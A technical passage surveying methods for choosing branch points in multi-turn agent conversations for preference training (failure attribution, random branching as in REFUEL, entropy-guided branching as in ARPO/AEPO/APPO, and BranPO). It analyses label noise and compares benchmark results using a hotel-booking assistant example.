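Most measurements come from transcripts of tool-using agents, where researchers call the task failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on Who&When, a benchmark whose labels mark the earliest step that caused each failure. The models named the exact step in 43% to 52% of the short transcripts, which average 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of the long ones, which average 29. Judging by the percentages, the test used only 63 short and 28 long transcripts, so the best and worst models differ by four transcripts on the long ones. The drop from short to long is more reliable, since all five models show it.

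Classifying a model's internal activations may be a better way to find the error than asking the model. Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations of small open models. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short transcripts, while the model named it in at most 14% when asked. The classifier needs labelled failures to learn from, and its accuracy was lower on long transcripts, at 29%.

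Results depend heavily on how the errors got into the transcripts. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a locator on labelled failures and tested it on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Errors | Average length | Random guess | Trained locator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | inserted on purpose | 6 steps | 31% | 91% |
| CatchBench | natural | 9 steps | 12% | 37% |
| TraceElephant | natural | 27 steps | 9% | 27% |

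The inserted errors are in shorter transcripts, which makes them easier to find by chance. But length can't explain the whole gap, because CatchBench transcripts are only a little longer and the score on them is less than half as high. A developer who tests an error finder on inserted errors will overestimate how well it works.

The closest measurement to customer dialogue is in *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). People labelled 8,509 assistant messages in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong, and a quarter of the runs came from tau2-bench. Of the twenty models given the same task, the best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, agreed with the human labels on the position of the first error in 65.8% of runs. The best score on the tau2-bench runs was 65.6%. These scores are higher partly because they include runs without errors, where a model scores a point by finding none.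 Two human annotators gave the same label to 89.1% of messages, so part of the difficulty is that people also disagree. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also describes step labels as costly and often ambiguous.

### What a wrong location costs

Suppose the first error in the hotel conversation is in turn 2, where the assistant promises the last room without checking the card. If the finder picks turn 3, the error falls in the shared prefix, and such pairs can't directly discourage it, however many there are. If the finder picks turn 1, the error is still in the suffix. Training on the whole suffix discourages it, along with some sound turns, but training on the branch turn alone only compares two acceptable openings. With a long trained span, it is therefore safer to branch too early than too late. Models used as finders may tend to branch too late. Fan and colleagues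 found that the strongest commercial model and the strongest open one both labelled too many messages as correct, and a finder that overlooks the first error will pick a later one.

A better rollout doesn't prove that the finder picked the right turn. Suppose the assistant's reply at the turn it picked makes no difference, and every rollout from there has a 30% chance of success. At least one of five rollouts will then succeed 83% of the time. The developer gets a pair whose branch turn had nothing to do with the outcome, and a good reply is labeled as the worse one in the dataset. A rollout from before turn 1 can also succeed because the assistant happens to avoid the mistake it made in turn 3.

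*FALAT* (2026) defines a decisive error as one whose correction would recover the final outcome. To test for one, a developer can compare the success rates of rollouts from just before and just after the suspected turn, and discard the preference pair if the rates are similar. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a related method, CausalFlow, which intervenes on steps to find those that cause failures, then pairs each wrong step with a corrected one.

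*GPO* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to compare rates instead of single outcomes. It shows that step-by-step DPO has the same solution as imitation that weights each step in proportion to $e^{A/\beta}$. Here $A$ is the step's advantage, which measures how much the step raises the expected result above the model's average from that point. This equivalence holds when the reference model samples both steps in a pair after the same prefix and the labels follow the advantage. A label from a single rollout is a noisy estimate of the advantage.

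A developer could also check the error finder's top few candidates instead of only the first. On CatchBench, the locator by Duan and colleagues ranked the right step first in 37% of cases and among its top three in 78%. The developer could run rollouts around each of the three and keep the turn where the success rate falls most. This takes about three times as many simulated conversations, which uses up much of the computation saved by using an error finder.

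### Early errors that later turns can repair

The first error often doesn't decide the outcome. In the successful tau2-bench runs that Fan and colleagues studied, 8% of the assistant's messages were wrong, or about one per run at an average of 12.6 messages. The assistant either corrected these mistakes or succeeded despite them.

*BranPO* tested such recoveries with two small Qwen models that answer questions by searching for documents, using 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. For each question, the program stopped a run just before the final answer and sampled 32 new continuations from that point. The share of questions with at least one correct continuation was 10 to 25 percentage points higher than the share that a single continuation got right. The paper calls this "non-monotonic correctness", meaning that a flawed state can still lead to success and a promising one can still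 fail.

This shows that recovery is possible, but not that it is likely. If each continuation has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 32 will succeed 48% of the time. Some first tries may also have failed because of a careless final answer after a sound search, and a continuation that succeeds in those cases hasn't recovered from an earlier error. Recovery may be harder with a customer, who may hang up after losing a room, than with a search engine, which returns the same documents however badly the agent behaved earlier.

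An assistant will still sometimes make mistakes after training, and first-error pairs don't teach it what to do next. If the finder works perfectly, no shared prefix contains an error. The chosen versions mostly avoid the mistake, so only the rejected ones are sure to contain it. Depending on the trained span, the loss either excludes the assistant's attempts to correct the mistake or penalizes them.

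To train recovery, some pairs have to branch after an error. In the hotel example, the shared prefix would run through the failed payment in turn 3, and the versions would split at turn 4. The chosen assistant offers a room in a sister hotel nearby, and the rejected one only apologizes. DPO suits such pairs because the failed payment is in the shared prefix, which the loss doesn't reward.

### Turns that are weak but not wrong

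An acceptable turn can still leave a lot of room for improvement. In turn 1, the hotel assistant asks how many guests are coming and when they will arrive. It could also have asked whether the customer wanted to pay with the card on file, which would have brought up the expired card at the start. No reviewer would call its question an error, so the first-error rule never branches there. The question stays in the shared prefix of every pair, and only drift can change it.

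Successful conversations are also left out, because the procedure starts from failures. An assistant that completes a booking after nine unnecessary questions produces no pair, although its customers would prefer two questions. SDPO's criteria partly avoid this problem because they are based on room for improvement instead of mistakes, but SDPO applies them only to conversations with a goal score below 7, so it misses weak openings in conversations that turned out well.

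## What happens when you branch at a random turn?

A random draw can reach turns that the first-error rule skips, such as the hotel assistant's acceptable but improvable question in turn 1, any turn of a conversation that ended well, or the turn after a failed payment. It also doesn't require anyone to find an error first. But many draws land on turns that make little difference to the outcome, and the labels there are close to random.

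### One round of REFUEL

The most developed version of this idea is REFUEL, which Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, designed for dialogue. It is a reinforcement-learning method and not DPO, so it works with scores from a reward model instead of labels, but its data have the shape of branched pairs. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program draws a turn at random, with every turn of the conversation equally likely.
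2. The current model talks to a user up to that turn, which produces the shared prefix.
3. The model samples two separate replies to that prefix.
4. The model carries on both versions to the end.
5. The reward model scores the two complete conversations.
6. A training step moves the model towards the reply whose conversation scored higher, by an amount that depends on the difference in score.

The next round starts again with the updated model. Write $\delta_b$ and $\delta_b'$ for the log-ratios of the two replies at the branch turn, and $R$ and $R'$ for the final rewards. The loss for one pair is

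$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\big(\delta_b-\delta_b'\big)-\big(R-R'\big)\Big)^2$$

The reference model is the one that produced this round's conversations, and the positive constant $\eta$ sets how strongly a difference in reward should move the model. Only the branch turn is trained. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin widens, but REFUEL trains the margin toward a target, $\eta(R-R')$. If the two hotel conversations score 1 and 0 and $\eta=1$, the target margin is 1, which makes the odds of the first reply against the second about 2.7 times what they were under the reference model. If both conversations score the same, the target is zero.

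With a simulated user, the program saves some work by using the first complete conversation as one of the two versions. For a five-turn conversation, it generates five assistant messages for the first version and an average of three more for the second, but the loss uses only two of them.

### Why one pair of rollouts is right on average

Running both versions to the end matters because a reply's value often depends on what comes after it. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that either answers a question directly or asks for more details. A rater who sees only the two replies can't tell which is better, because that depends on what the user would say next and whether the chatbot would make good use of it.

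Let $Q(x,y)$ be the expected final reward if the assistant gives reply $y$ after the prefix $x$ and the current model writes all the later turns. A single rollout gives one reward $R$, which may be far from $Q(x,y)$ because the user and the model both vary. But its average over many rollouts is $Q(x,y)$ by definition, and the same holds for the other reply, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R-R'] = Q(x,y)-Q(x,y')$$

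The difference in reward between two rollouts is therefore an unbiased estimate of how much better one reply is than the other. A least-squares loss suits this estimate because predicting the average of the targets minimizes the loss. The reward model doesn't have to score individual turns.

For example, suppose one reply leads to a booking 70% of the time and the other 50%, with a reward of 1 for a booking and 0 otherwise. The difference in reward is +1 in 35% of pairs, −1 in 15% and 0 in the remaining half. The average difference is 0.2, which is the true gap, although no single pair has that difference.

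DPO needs a label for which reply is better, so a developer who uses success or failure as the reward has to discard the pairs in which both versions succeed or both fail. In the remaining decisive pairs, the odds that the label favors the first reply equal the odds of success after that reply divided by the odds of success after the other. Here, those odds of success are 7/3 and 1, so the label favors the first reply 70% of the time. This is the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO, with the logarithm of the odds of success as the reward. The target margin for DPO on these pairs is therefore $\log(7/3)/\beta$, or about 8.5 with $\beta=0.1$. DPO favors the same reply as REFUEL, but by a different amount.

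Both results hold only if the current model writes the continuations. If a stronger model finishes the conversations, the estimate measures how good the reply is when the stronger model continues from it. For example, asking for a new card gets a high estimate if the stronger model then processes it correctly, even if the current model would ignore the number.

### What the guarantee covers

Gao and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the models REFUEL produces earns nearly as much reward as any comparison model whose behavior the training conversations cover. The shortfall has two parts, both proportional to the number of turns. One shrinks with more rounds. The other depends on how accurately the trained model fits the reward differences and how well the conversations cover the comparison model's behavior.

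Coverage is measured by dividing the rival's chance of reaching each prefix by the current model's chance, and doing the same for each reply. The guarantee requires both ratios to be finite, and the second part of the shortfall grows with the square root of their largest values. Suppose a rival hotel assistant asks about payment in turn 1 in half of its conversations, while the current one does so in one of a hundred. The ratio is 50, which makes that part about seven times as large as it would be with a ratio of 1. If the current assistant never asks, the guarantee doesn't apply to this rival. Random branching compares replies that the model already gives now and then, so it can't discover one that the model never gives.

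The proof also assumes that the fit is good on average over uniformly drawn turns. A rule that never branches at turn 1 would leave that turn's error out of the average, so the proof would no longer hold. The theorem starts from a model that picks replies uniformly at random, whereas in practice training starts from a capable language model, which already covers many good replies. The theorem also doesn't identify which of the models is the good one.

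### The price in noise

Unbiased estimates can still be very noisy. The table shows what happens with one rollout per reply:

| Success rates of the two replies | Decisive pairs | Decisive pairs with the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 52% and 50% | 50% | 52% |
| 95% and 90% | 14% | 68% |

The second row is typical of a turn that hardly matters. Half the pairs are still decisive, so they enter the dataset looking just like the informative ones, but their labels are almost random. In the third row, the assistant succeeds most of the time, so both versions usually succeed and six of every seven pairs are useless for DPO.

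It takes about 25 decisive pairs to distinguish a label that is right 70% of the time from a coin toss by two standard errors. For a label that is right 52% of the time, it takes about 2,500. Since only half the pairs are decisive and each pair takes two rollouts, that means 100 rollouts in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

Suppose a five-turn conversation has one important turn, where the success rates are 70% and 50%, and four minor turns, where they are 52% and 50%. Of 1,000 pairs branched at random turns, 500 are decisive. Only 100 of these branch at the important turn, and 278 of the 500 labels (56%) are right. An error finder that always picked the important turn would raise this to 70%, and one that picked it half the time and a minor turn otherwise would reach 61%.

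The real figures could be worse, because two replies sampled at the important turn may do the same thing. If the assistant asks for a new card 30% of the time and otherwise charges the old one, only 42% of pairs contain one reply of each kind.

Wrong labels on minor turns mostly cancel out over many pairs, as they do for the routine turns that Pernot and Retault analyzed. But each pair still takes computing time.

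*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) addresses the same waste in testing customer-service agents, where repeated conversations regenerate nearly identical logins and diagnostic questions and diverge at only a few points. Its method asks a language model which user message would change the agent's behavior most if it were different, then resumes the conversation from there with a new message. With a fixed number of conversations, this found 16.2 failures per 100,000 agent tokens, compared with 13.6 when every conversation started from the beginning. Some of that gain comes from not generating the openings again. The paper also doesn't compare its method with branching at random, so the result is only indirect evidence that choosing the turn helps.

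### Buying cleaner labels

More rollouts per reply make the label more reliable. If two replies have success rates of 70% and 50%, and each gets three independent rollouts, the better reply has more successes in 76% of the pairs that aren't tied. With 27 rollouts each, that rises to about 95%. But if the success rates are 52% and 50%, the figure is only about 56% even with 27 rollouts each. Extra rollouts help most at turns where the choice of reply matters, and random branching doesn't favor those turns.

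*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* uses this approach with DPO on dialogue. According to its main text, the branch turn comes from a range of dialogue steps, so that training covers early and late decisions. The appendix gives a much narrower range, with every tree having eight coach turns and branching at turns 4 and 6. Each branch has three coach messages with three client responses to each, which gives 81 complete conversations per tree. The first three coach turns never branch, so DPO gives them no direct signal.

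Sibling messages get the same number of rollouts. Each candidate at turn 4 leads to 27 of the 81 endings, and each candidate at turn 6 leads to three. If the numbers were unequal, a message with few rollouts would have a less stable average and could rank first or last by luck. The 27 endings share many of their turns, though, so they provide less information than 27 independent rollouts.

A language model judge rates every coach message from 1 to 5 on three skills: encouraging the client's own reasons to change, handling reluctance, and empathy. A message's value on each skill is its own rating plus a discounted average of the ratings further down the tree. Two messages become a pair only if one is at least as good as the other on all three skills and better on at least one. Each round produces three trees with up to 90 possible coach pairs, of which about 50 to 70 meet this condition.

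A trained practitioner agreed with the judge on 62 of 80 pairs drawn from those with the largest differences in value. They agreed on 18 of 20 pairs in round 3, 13 of 20 in round 9 and 15 of 20 in round 12. The suggested explanation for the lower agreement in later rounds is that both messages tend to be competent once the coach has improved, leaving only subtle differences to judge. This corresponds to moving from the first row of the table above towards the second. The samples are small, but the same trend is likely in any method that compares a model's own replies.

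The coach's average rating rose from 2.57 before DPO to 4.25 after twelve rounds, in tests against a client model trained to be difficult. In the only training ablation, which kept the client model fixed, the coach reached 3.10. No experiment varied the branch turn. The tests rated only coach turns 4 to 8, so they can't show whether the first three turns got better or worse.

Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, branch at every turn instead of choosing one. They train a Llama-2-7B model as a counsellor for simulated patients who smoke or are obese. At each turn, the model samples several replies, and the program can continue the conversation for a few steps after each. GPT-3.5 scores the results, the best and worst replies form a pair, and the conversation goes on from the best one. They drop pairs with a score gap below 0.1, which removes some pairs whose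 ranking is close to random. But the scores are noisy, so the best and worst of several will often differ by more than 0.1 by chance, and the filter keeps those pairs.

When replies were scored without continuing the conversation, the model's average score rose from 3.45 to 3.78 after four rounds of DPO, then fell to 3.57 after seven. Baruch and colleagues found that continuing the conversation five steps before scoring gave higher and more stable scores. GPT-3.5 simulated the patients, labelled the training pairs and graded the final conversations, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning GPT-3.5's preferences.

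### Why the model should write its own prefixes

A developer who already has a dataset of conversations could save time by branching them at random turns. The model would then train on situations that the dataset's assistant got into, which may differ from the ones the model gets into itself. Suppose the dataset's assistant nearly always checks the card in turn 2, so an expired card goes unnoticed in 1% of its conversations, while the model in training seldom checks and misses an expired card in 30% of its own. Among 1,000 pairs that branch at turn 3, about 10 would let the model practise this situation if the prefixes came from the dataset, compared with about 300 if they were on-policy (written by the model itself).

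Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch covariate shift. It gets worse over a conversation, because each unusual reply makes the next prefix less like those in the dataset. It also affects the guarantee, which compares the rival with the model's own conversations, because a small error on the dataset's conversations doesn't imply a small error on the model's.

Gao and colleagues tested both choices, the branch turn and the source of the prefix, on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks. They took the user's questions from the datasets and kept them the same whatever the assistant replied. They trained Llama 3 8B, and GPT-4 compared its conversations with the starting model's on 500 test prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model. All four methods use the same kind of regression loss, and the last is REFUEL.

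| Branch turn | Prefix from | Helpful-harmless | UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | dataset | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| Last | current model | 80.2% | 73.4% |
| Random | dataset | 78.6% | 34.4% |
| Random | current model | 82.8% | 79.6% |

Random branching with on-policy prefixes did best on both datasets. Its 2.6-point lead over last-turn training on the helpful-harmless data is within the noise, since each win rate has a standard error of nearly two points. Its 6.2-point lead on UltraInteract is more convincing.

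The drop to 34.4% means that training made the model worse than it was at the start. The reward model's average score also fell, to −0.25 compared with 0.82 to 0.93 for the other three methods, so the result isn't specific to GPT-4's judgement. It isn't specific to this loss either, because a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, RLOO, fell to 33.3% on the same kind of data.

Covariate shift, which Gao and colleagues credit for the general advantage of on-policy prefixes, can't alone explain such a large drop. Last-turn training also used dataset prefixes and reached 70.4%, and random branching from dataset prefixes caused no such drop on the helpful-harmless data. The fixed questions may have contributed, because a user's follow-up in the dataset responds to the dataset's reply and may make no sense after a new one. With dataset prefixes, the conversation before the trained turn is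 always coherent, but the rollouts that determine its reward may not be. REFUEL's prefixes also contain mismatched questions, so its model can learn to handle them. This explanation is untested, but it is consistent with the results on UltraInteract with a simulated user, who responds to what the assistant actually said. In that setting, random branching from dataset prefixes did no harm. Its average win rate was 54.2%, the same as last-turn training with on-policy prefixes, while REFUEL reached 56.6%.

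A similar test with the simulated user compared three versions of DPO. Branching at random turns of dataset conversations won 52.7% of comparisons on average. Training on the last turn won 51.6% with dataset prefixes and 53.7% with on-policy prefixes. These differences are small, and no version combined random turns with on-policy prefixes. The evidence for that combination comes from REFUEL, which uses a different loss.

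Even a prefix that comes from the model can be unrepresentative. Baruch and colleagues always continue from the best of several replies, so later prefixes contain better conversations than the model would have on its own. The counsellor model therefore gets little practice at recovering from its own weaker replies.

### Labels go out of date

In a DPO dataset collected once, the prefixes and continuations are on-policy only at the first training step. For example, asking for a new card may be worth little early on because the assistant mishandles the number in turn 4. After some training, the assistant handles the number well, so asking is worth more, but the labels still reflect the old turn 4. REFUEL samples new conversations in every round, so it counts as an online method. It used two large rounds with the simulated user and a new batch of 32 conversations for every update with the fixed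 questions.

Lang and colleagues saw something like this in an experiment with small T5 models, in which a teacher explains a topic to a simulated student. They compared three sources of feedback:

- A judge compares two replies to the same prefix and estimates their effect on the whole conversation.
- The program continues both replies to the end, and the judge compares the outcomes, as in random branching.
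- The judge compares two complete conversations that share only the topic.

With the standard RLHF algorithm, the teacher trained on complete conversations beat the one trained on continued replies in 59% of comparisons. More surprisingly, continuing the replies to the end didn't help, as the teacher trained that way won only 48.5% of comparisons against the one trained on immediate judgements.

Lang and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The effect of one reply on a whole conversation is hard to capture, so a model trained to predict it will be inaccurate. Estimates of a reply's value also become biased as the teacher changes. Finally, comparing two replies to the same prefix shows only which is better from there, not whether another path through the conversation would have been better than both.

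The bias from a changing model applies directly to DPO on a fixed dataset, and collecting new rollouts reduces it. The objection about other paths is weaker if branching covers all turns. The proof for REFUEL uses a standard result in reinforcement learning. The difference in expected reward between two models is the sum, over all turns, of how much better the second model's reply is on average than the first's when the first model finishes the conversation. Comparisons at each turn can therefore improve the whole conversation if they include the opening turns and the prefixes that the better model would reach.

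The winning method trained a separate network to estimate how well a conversation was going at each turn, and used those estimates to assign credit. DPO has no such network, so the experiment doesn't show that DPO should train on whole conversations.

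## What happens when you branch where the model is uncertain?

Random branching uses many rollouts on turns that hardly affect the outcome, and models that look for the first error often pick the wrong turn. The model's own uncertainty seems easier to use, because nobody has to judge whether a turn was good or bad. But people use "uncertain" to mean that the next words are hard to predict, that the outcome of the conversation is hard to predict, or that a judge (usually another language model) considers the turn critical. These definitions can select different turns, and none of them directly measures how much the choice of reply changes the outcome, which is what a developer wants to know.

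### A varied greeting and a habitual mistake

The usual measure of how hard the next words are to predict is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to option $i$. Entropy is zero if the model is certain and $\log n$ if $n$ options are equally likely.

Suppose every customer's card has expired. In turn 1, the hotel assistant uses one of eight equally likely greetings, which make no difference to the booking. In turn 3, it charges the old card 90% of the time and asks for a new one 10% of the time. The booking succeeds in 10% of conversations where the assistant charges the old card and in 80% of those where it asks for a new one.

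| | Greeting in turn 1 | Ask or charge in turn 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the choice | 2.08 | 0.33 |
| Success rate of rollouts from just before the choice | 17% | 17% |
| Variance of the outcome (1 for a booking, 0 otherwise) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Share of that variance due to the choice | 0% | 31% |

A rule based on entropy would branch at the greeting, while a rule based on the spread of outcomes would score both points the same, because the booking is equally uncertain at each. Two rollouts that split at the greeting can still end differently, but only because of what happens later.

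When the model chooses between two replies, the choice contributes $q(1-q)d^2$ to the variance of the outcome, where $q$ is the probability of one reply and $d$ is the difference between their success rates. In turn 3 that is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.7^2$, or about 0.044. Entropy depends on $q$ but not on $d$. The total variance of the outcome also includes randomness from every later turn and from the customer's replies.

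Entropy still matters because it affects how easily resampling produces a different reply. At turn 3, two samples contain one reply of each kind only 18% of the time, and it takes 22 samples to have a 90% chance of at least one request for a new card. A habitual mistake is therefore hard to find through entropy, and it also takes many samples to get a better reply for the chosen version.

### Branching after a tool result

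Most work on entropy-guided branching uses reinforcement learning on agents that search the web or run code. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, measured the entropy of such agents token by token. It rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result, and more after search results than after Python output. Their method, ARPO, therefore branches after tool results. It allows 16 rollouts per question, starts eight from the beginning and reserves eight for branches.

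The program records the entropy of the first few tokens of each rollout. After every tool result, it measures the entropy of the same number of new tokens and computes

$$P = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta H$$

where $\Delta H$ is the total rise in entropy since the opening, divided by the size of the model's vocabulary. If $P$ is above a threshold $\tau$, the program starts extra continuations from that point. It stops branching once it has used up the budget.

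The settings are $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.5$. Since $\alpha$ equals $\tau$, the rule is to branch whenever entropy is above its opening level, and the value of $\beta$ makes no difference. Even a threshold of 0.51 would prevent all branching, because with a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, the largest possible rise in entropy over 50 tokens would add less than 0.002 to $P$. Dong and colleagues report that performance depended on the weight given to entropy and was best at 0.4, so their code may scale the change in entropy differently from the formula.

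On ten maths and question-answering tasks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 58.3 after training with ARPO, which branches at high-entropy points, and 56.5 after GRPO, the standard method that scores whole rollouts. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.3 after ARPO and 51.1 after GRPO. ARPO also used about half as many tool calls in training. But the methods it was compared with don't branch, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from choosing high-entropy points and how much would come from branching anywhere.

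*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) objects that branching after the tool result leaves the tool call fixed. If the agent ran the wrong code or searched for the wrong thing, every branch starts from that mistake. In the hotel example, the refusal from the payment system would probably raise the entropy at the start of turn 4. The program would branch there, so every branch would share the attempt to charge the expired card. A DPO pair from that point could teach the assistant to recover from the failed payment, but not to check the card before charging it.

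Measuring uncertainty at the tool call avoids this. Exact entropy requires the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The model's average confidence in the tokens it wrote is much easier to compute, and the paper found that it tracks entropy closely. In failed rollouts, the correlation between the two at tool-call tokens had an absolute value of 0.84.

### When a few conversations take all the branches

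An agent that is uncertain at one turn tends to be uncertain at the next. *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to ARPO by an overlapping team, found that 56.5% of ARPO's high-entropy tool-call turns came directly before or after another one, with up to six in a row. As a result, 93.4% of the branches fell on only one to three rollouts.

AEPO multiplies $P$ by $1 - 0.2l$, where $l$ is the number of consecutive high-entropy branches just before that point. With ARPO's other settings, one preceding branch lowers $P$ from about 0.5 to 0.4, so the penalty in effect forbids branching twice in a row. In a sample of ten training steps, ARPO typically branched two or three rollouts, while AEPO could spread its branches over all eight.

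On the same kind of tasks, AEPO averaged 60.1 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 58.3 for ARPO. With Llama, AEPO averaged 56.3 and ARPO 55.3. AEPO also changes how the training step treats high-entropy tokens, so the better spread of branches may account for only part of the gain.

The concentration would matter for DPO too, because 100 pairs from one confused customer conversation would contain much the same prefix 100 times. Limiting the number of pairs per conversation would prevent this.

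Entropy can also determine how much each token counts in training rather than where to branch. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives extra weight to uncertain tokens that follow a successful tool call. It first discards rollouts in which every tool call failed, because the extra weight would amplify the noise in them.

### High entropy without consequences

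In *APPO*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-entropy tokens are good places to branch. They sampled new continuations from many points in the rollouts of a tool-using agent and grouped the points by entropy. Points with higher entropy did not reliably have a wider spread of outcomes. High-entropy points were also spread throughout the agent's reasoning rather than concentrated around tool calls. Some of the high-entropy tokens were words such as "verify" and "break", which can change the direction of the reasoning, but many were rare nouns such as "march" and "november", which are comparable to the hotel assistant's greeting.

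Their method multiplies a token's entropy by a second number meant to capture the token's consequences, as $d$ does in the formula above. Measuring the consequences directly would take many rollouts per token, so they instead use how much more likely the latest training steps have made the text that follows the token, with the weight halving every 32 tokens. This reflects what training has recently favored, which is related to success but not the same.

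On five question-answering tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, ARPO averaged 52.7 and APPO 58.1. When Wang and colleagues kept the rest of APPO but chose branch points by entropy alone, the average fell to 56.3, so APPO's method of choosing branch points accounts for about a third of its gain over ARPO. With Llama, switching to entropy alone lowered APPO's average from 57.9 to 57.0.

They also prove that their method gives a less noisy training signal than random branching with the same computing budget. However, the proof assumes that outcomes vary more at points with a higher score, which is the claim in doubt. Their ablation doesn't resolve that doubt because it replaces the score with entropy, not with a random choice.

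### Looking for the turn where the success rate jumps

A developer can check an error finder's choice of turn by comparing success rates before and after it. The developer can also choose the branch turn directly by making this comparison at several points in a conversation. *BranPO* lists several reinforcement-learning methods that use such success-rate estimates, including VinePPO, which works with tokens, and ReasonRAG, which works with turns.

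The turn-3 example shows a weakness of this approach. The success rate just before turn 3 is 17%. If the assistant charges the old card, the rate falls only 7 points, to 10%, because the 17% already reflects how often the assistant makes this mistake. Distinguishing the two rates by two standard errors takes about 190 rollouts from each point. If the assistant asks for a new card, the rate jumps from 17% to 80%, which a handful of rollouts is enough to detect. When a mistake is habitual, it is much easier to find the important turn in a rare success than in a typical failure. A procedure that examines only failed conversations, like the search for the first error, cannot use those successes.

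Halving the search interval saves rollouts. In a 32-turn conversation, running 20 rollouts before each turn would take 640 rollouts. If the developer instead estimates the rate at the start and the midpoint, picks the half with the larger change and repeats, six estimates totaling 120 rollouts are enough to reach a single turn. But this can miss a mistake that the assistant later repairs, because a half in which the rate falls from 60% to 20% and climbs back to 60% shows no change.

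### BranPO's search from the end

BranPO chooses where to branch without estimating success rates. It cuts a finished rollout off just before the last step and samples new endings. It keeps only those that change a wrong answer to a correct one, or a correct answer to a wrong one. If there are none, it cuts one step earlier and tries again.

The number of attempts depends on how hard the question is:

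- If every initial rollout was correct, the program samples one new ending from before the last step.
- If the rollouts scored below 0.5 on average and the current one was wrong, it goes back up to three steps and samples up to two endings from each.
- Otherwise, it goes back up to two steps, again with up to two endings from each.

A failed attempt at a hard question thus gets up to six new endings. If each has a 10% chance of success, the program finds a correct one 47% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, it finds one 88% of the time.

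The result is a decisive pair, in which one branch succeeds and the other fails. DPO with success-or-failure labels already requires such pairs, so the filter would add nothing there. BranPO adds a search order, starting where chance after the branch has the least effect on the comparison. In a customer conversation, chance may affect the outcome even after the final turn, because the customer may still react to it.

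When one branch succeeds and another fails, GRPO would reward their shared prefix in the successful branch and penalize it in the failed one. BranPO instead gives the prefix the average reward of its branches and compares that with the averages for other rollouts on the same question. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a prefix with one successful and one failed branch gets 0.5. A prefix gets 1 or 0 only if the program found no branch with a different outcome.

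This makes the signal for early steps more stable, but the paper acknowledges that discarding the matching endings biases it. If a prefix leads to success 10% of the time and the program samples up to two new endings, the prefix gets 0.14 on average instead of 0.10. The bias is larger in individual cases, since a failed rollout gets 0.5 if the program finds one success. DPO has no term for early steps because the shared prefix cancels, so a developer who reused BranPO's pairs for DPO would keep the late comparisons but lose the training of early steps.

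Resampling near the end also teaches the agent to search more than it needs to, because endings that keep searching tend to succeed. To counter this, when a correct rollout is longer than the average correct one, BranPO samples up to five new endings from the second-to-last step. If a shorter ending is also correct, BranPO gives the extra step in the longer version no weight in training.

### How much of BranPO's lead comes from the branch point?

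The comparison covers four question-answering test sets. The scores below are average F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. Search-R1 and ASearcher are the training datasets, and ASearcher has the harder questions. Wang and colleagues describe Tree-GRPO as branching at randomly selected steps, so it serves as a rough baseline for random branching.

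| Method | Where it branches | Search-R1, Qwen2.5-7B | ASearcher, Qwen2.5-7B | ASearcher, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | nowhere | – | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Tree-GRPO | random steps | 48.1 | 52.5 | 53.4 |
| ARPO | high entropy after a tool result | 47.2 | 51.4 | 52.1 |
| AEPO | the same, with a penalty for repeats | 48.7 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| BranPO | backwards from the end, different outcomes only | 53.2 | 55.6 | 59.8 |

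The two entropy-guided methods scored about the same as random branching, with ARPO slightly below it and AEPO slightly above it in every column. With Qwen3-4B, both did worse than GRPO, which doesn't branch, even though they used 16 rollouts per question and GRPO used eight. The original ARPO and AEPO papers, by contrast, reported gains over GRPO. Those gains may not carry over to new settings, but the disagreement doesn't prove that entropy is useless, because the training data and models differ and the BranPO team ran the competing methods itself.

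BranPO had the highest average scores in the table, 2.6 to 2.8 points above GRPO and 2.7 to 4.9 above AEPO. But it also differs from the other methods in its filter, its budget, how it credits the prefix and how it treats redundant steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where it branches. On three test sets with Qwen3-4B, removing the difficulty-based budget lowered the score from 54.6 to 52.7, and removing the treatment of redundant steps lowered it to 53.7. Neither ablation changed only the branch point.

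Another experiment varied how far back the search goes. After the first stage of training on ASearcher, Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.7 with GRPO. BranPO scored 53.1 when it sampled up to four new endings from the last step alone, and 53.8 when it sampled up to four from each of the last three steps. Most of the gain came from resampling the last step, and searching further back added little. With two endings per step, going back three steps instead of one helped more, raising the score from 50.6 to 53.6, perhaps only because it tripled the number of attempts.

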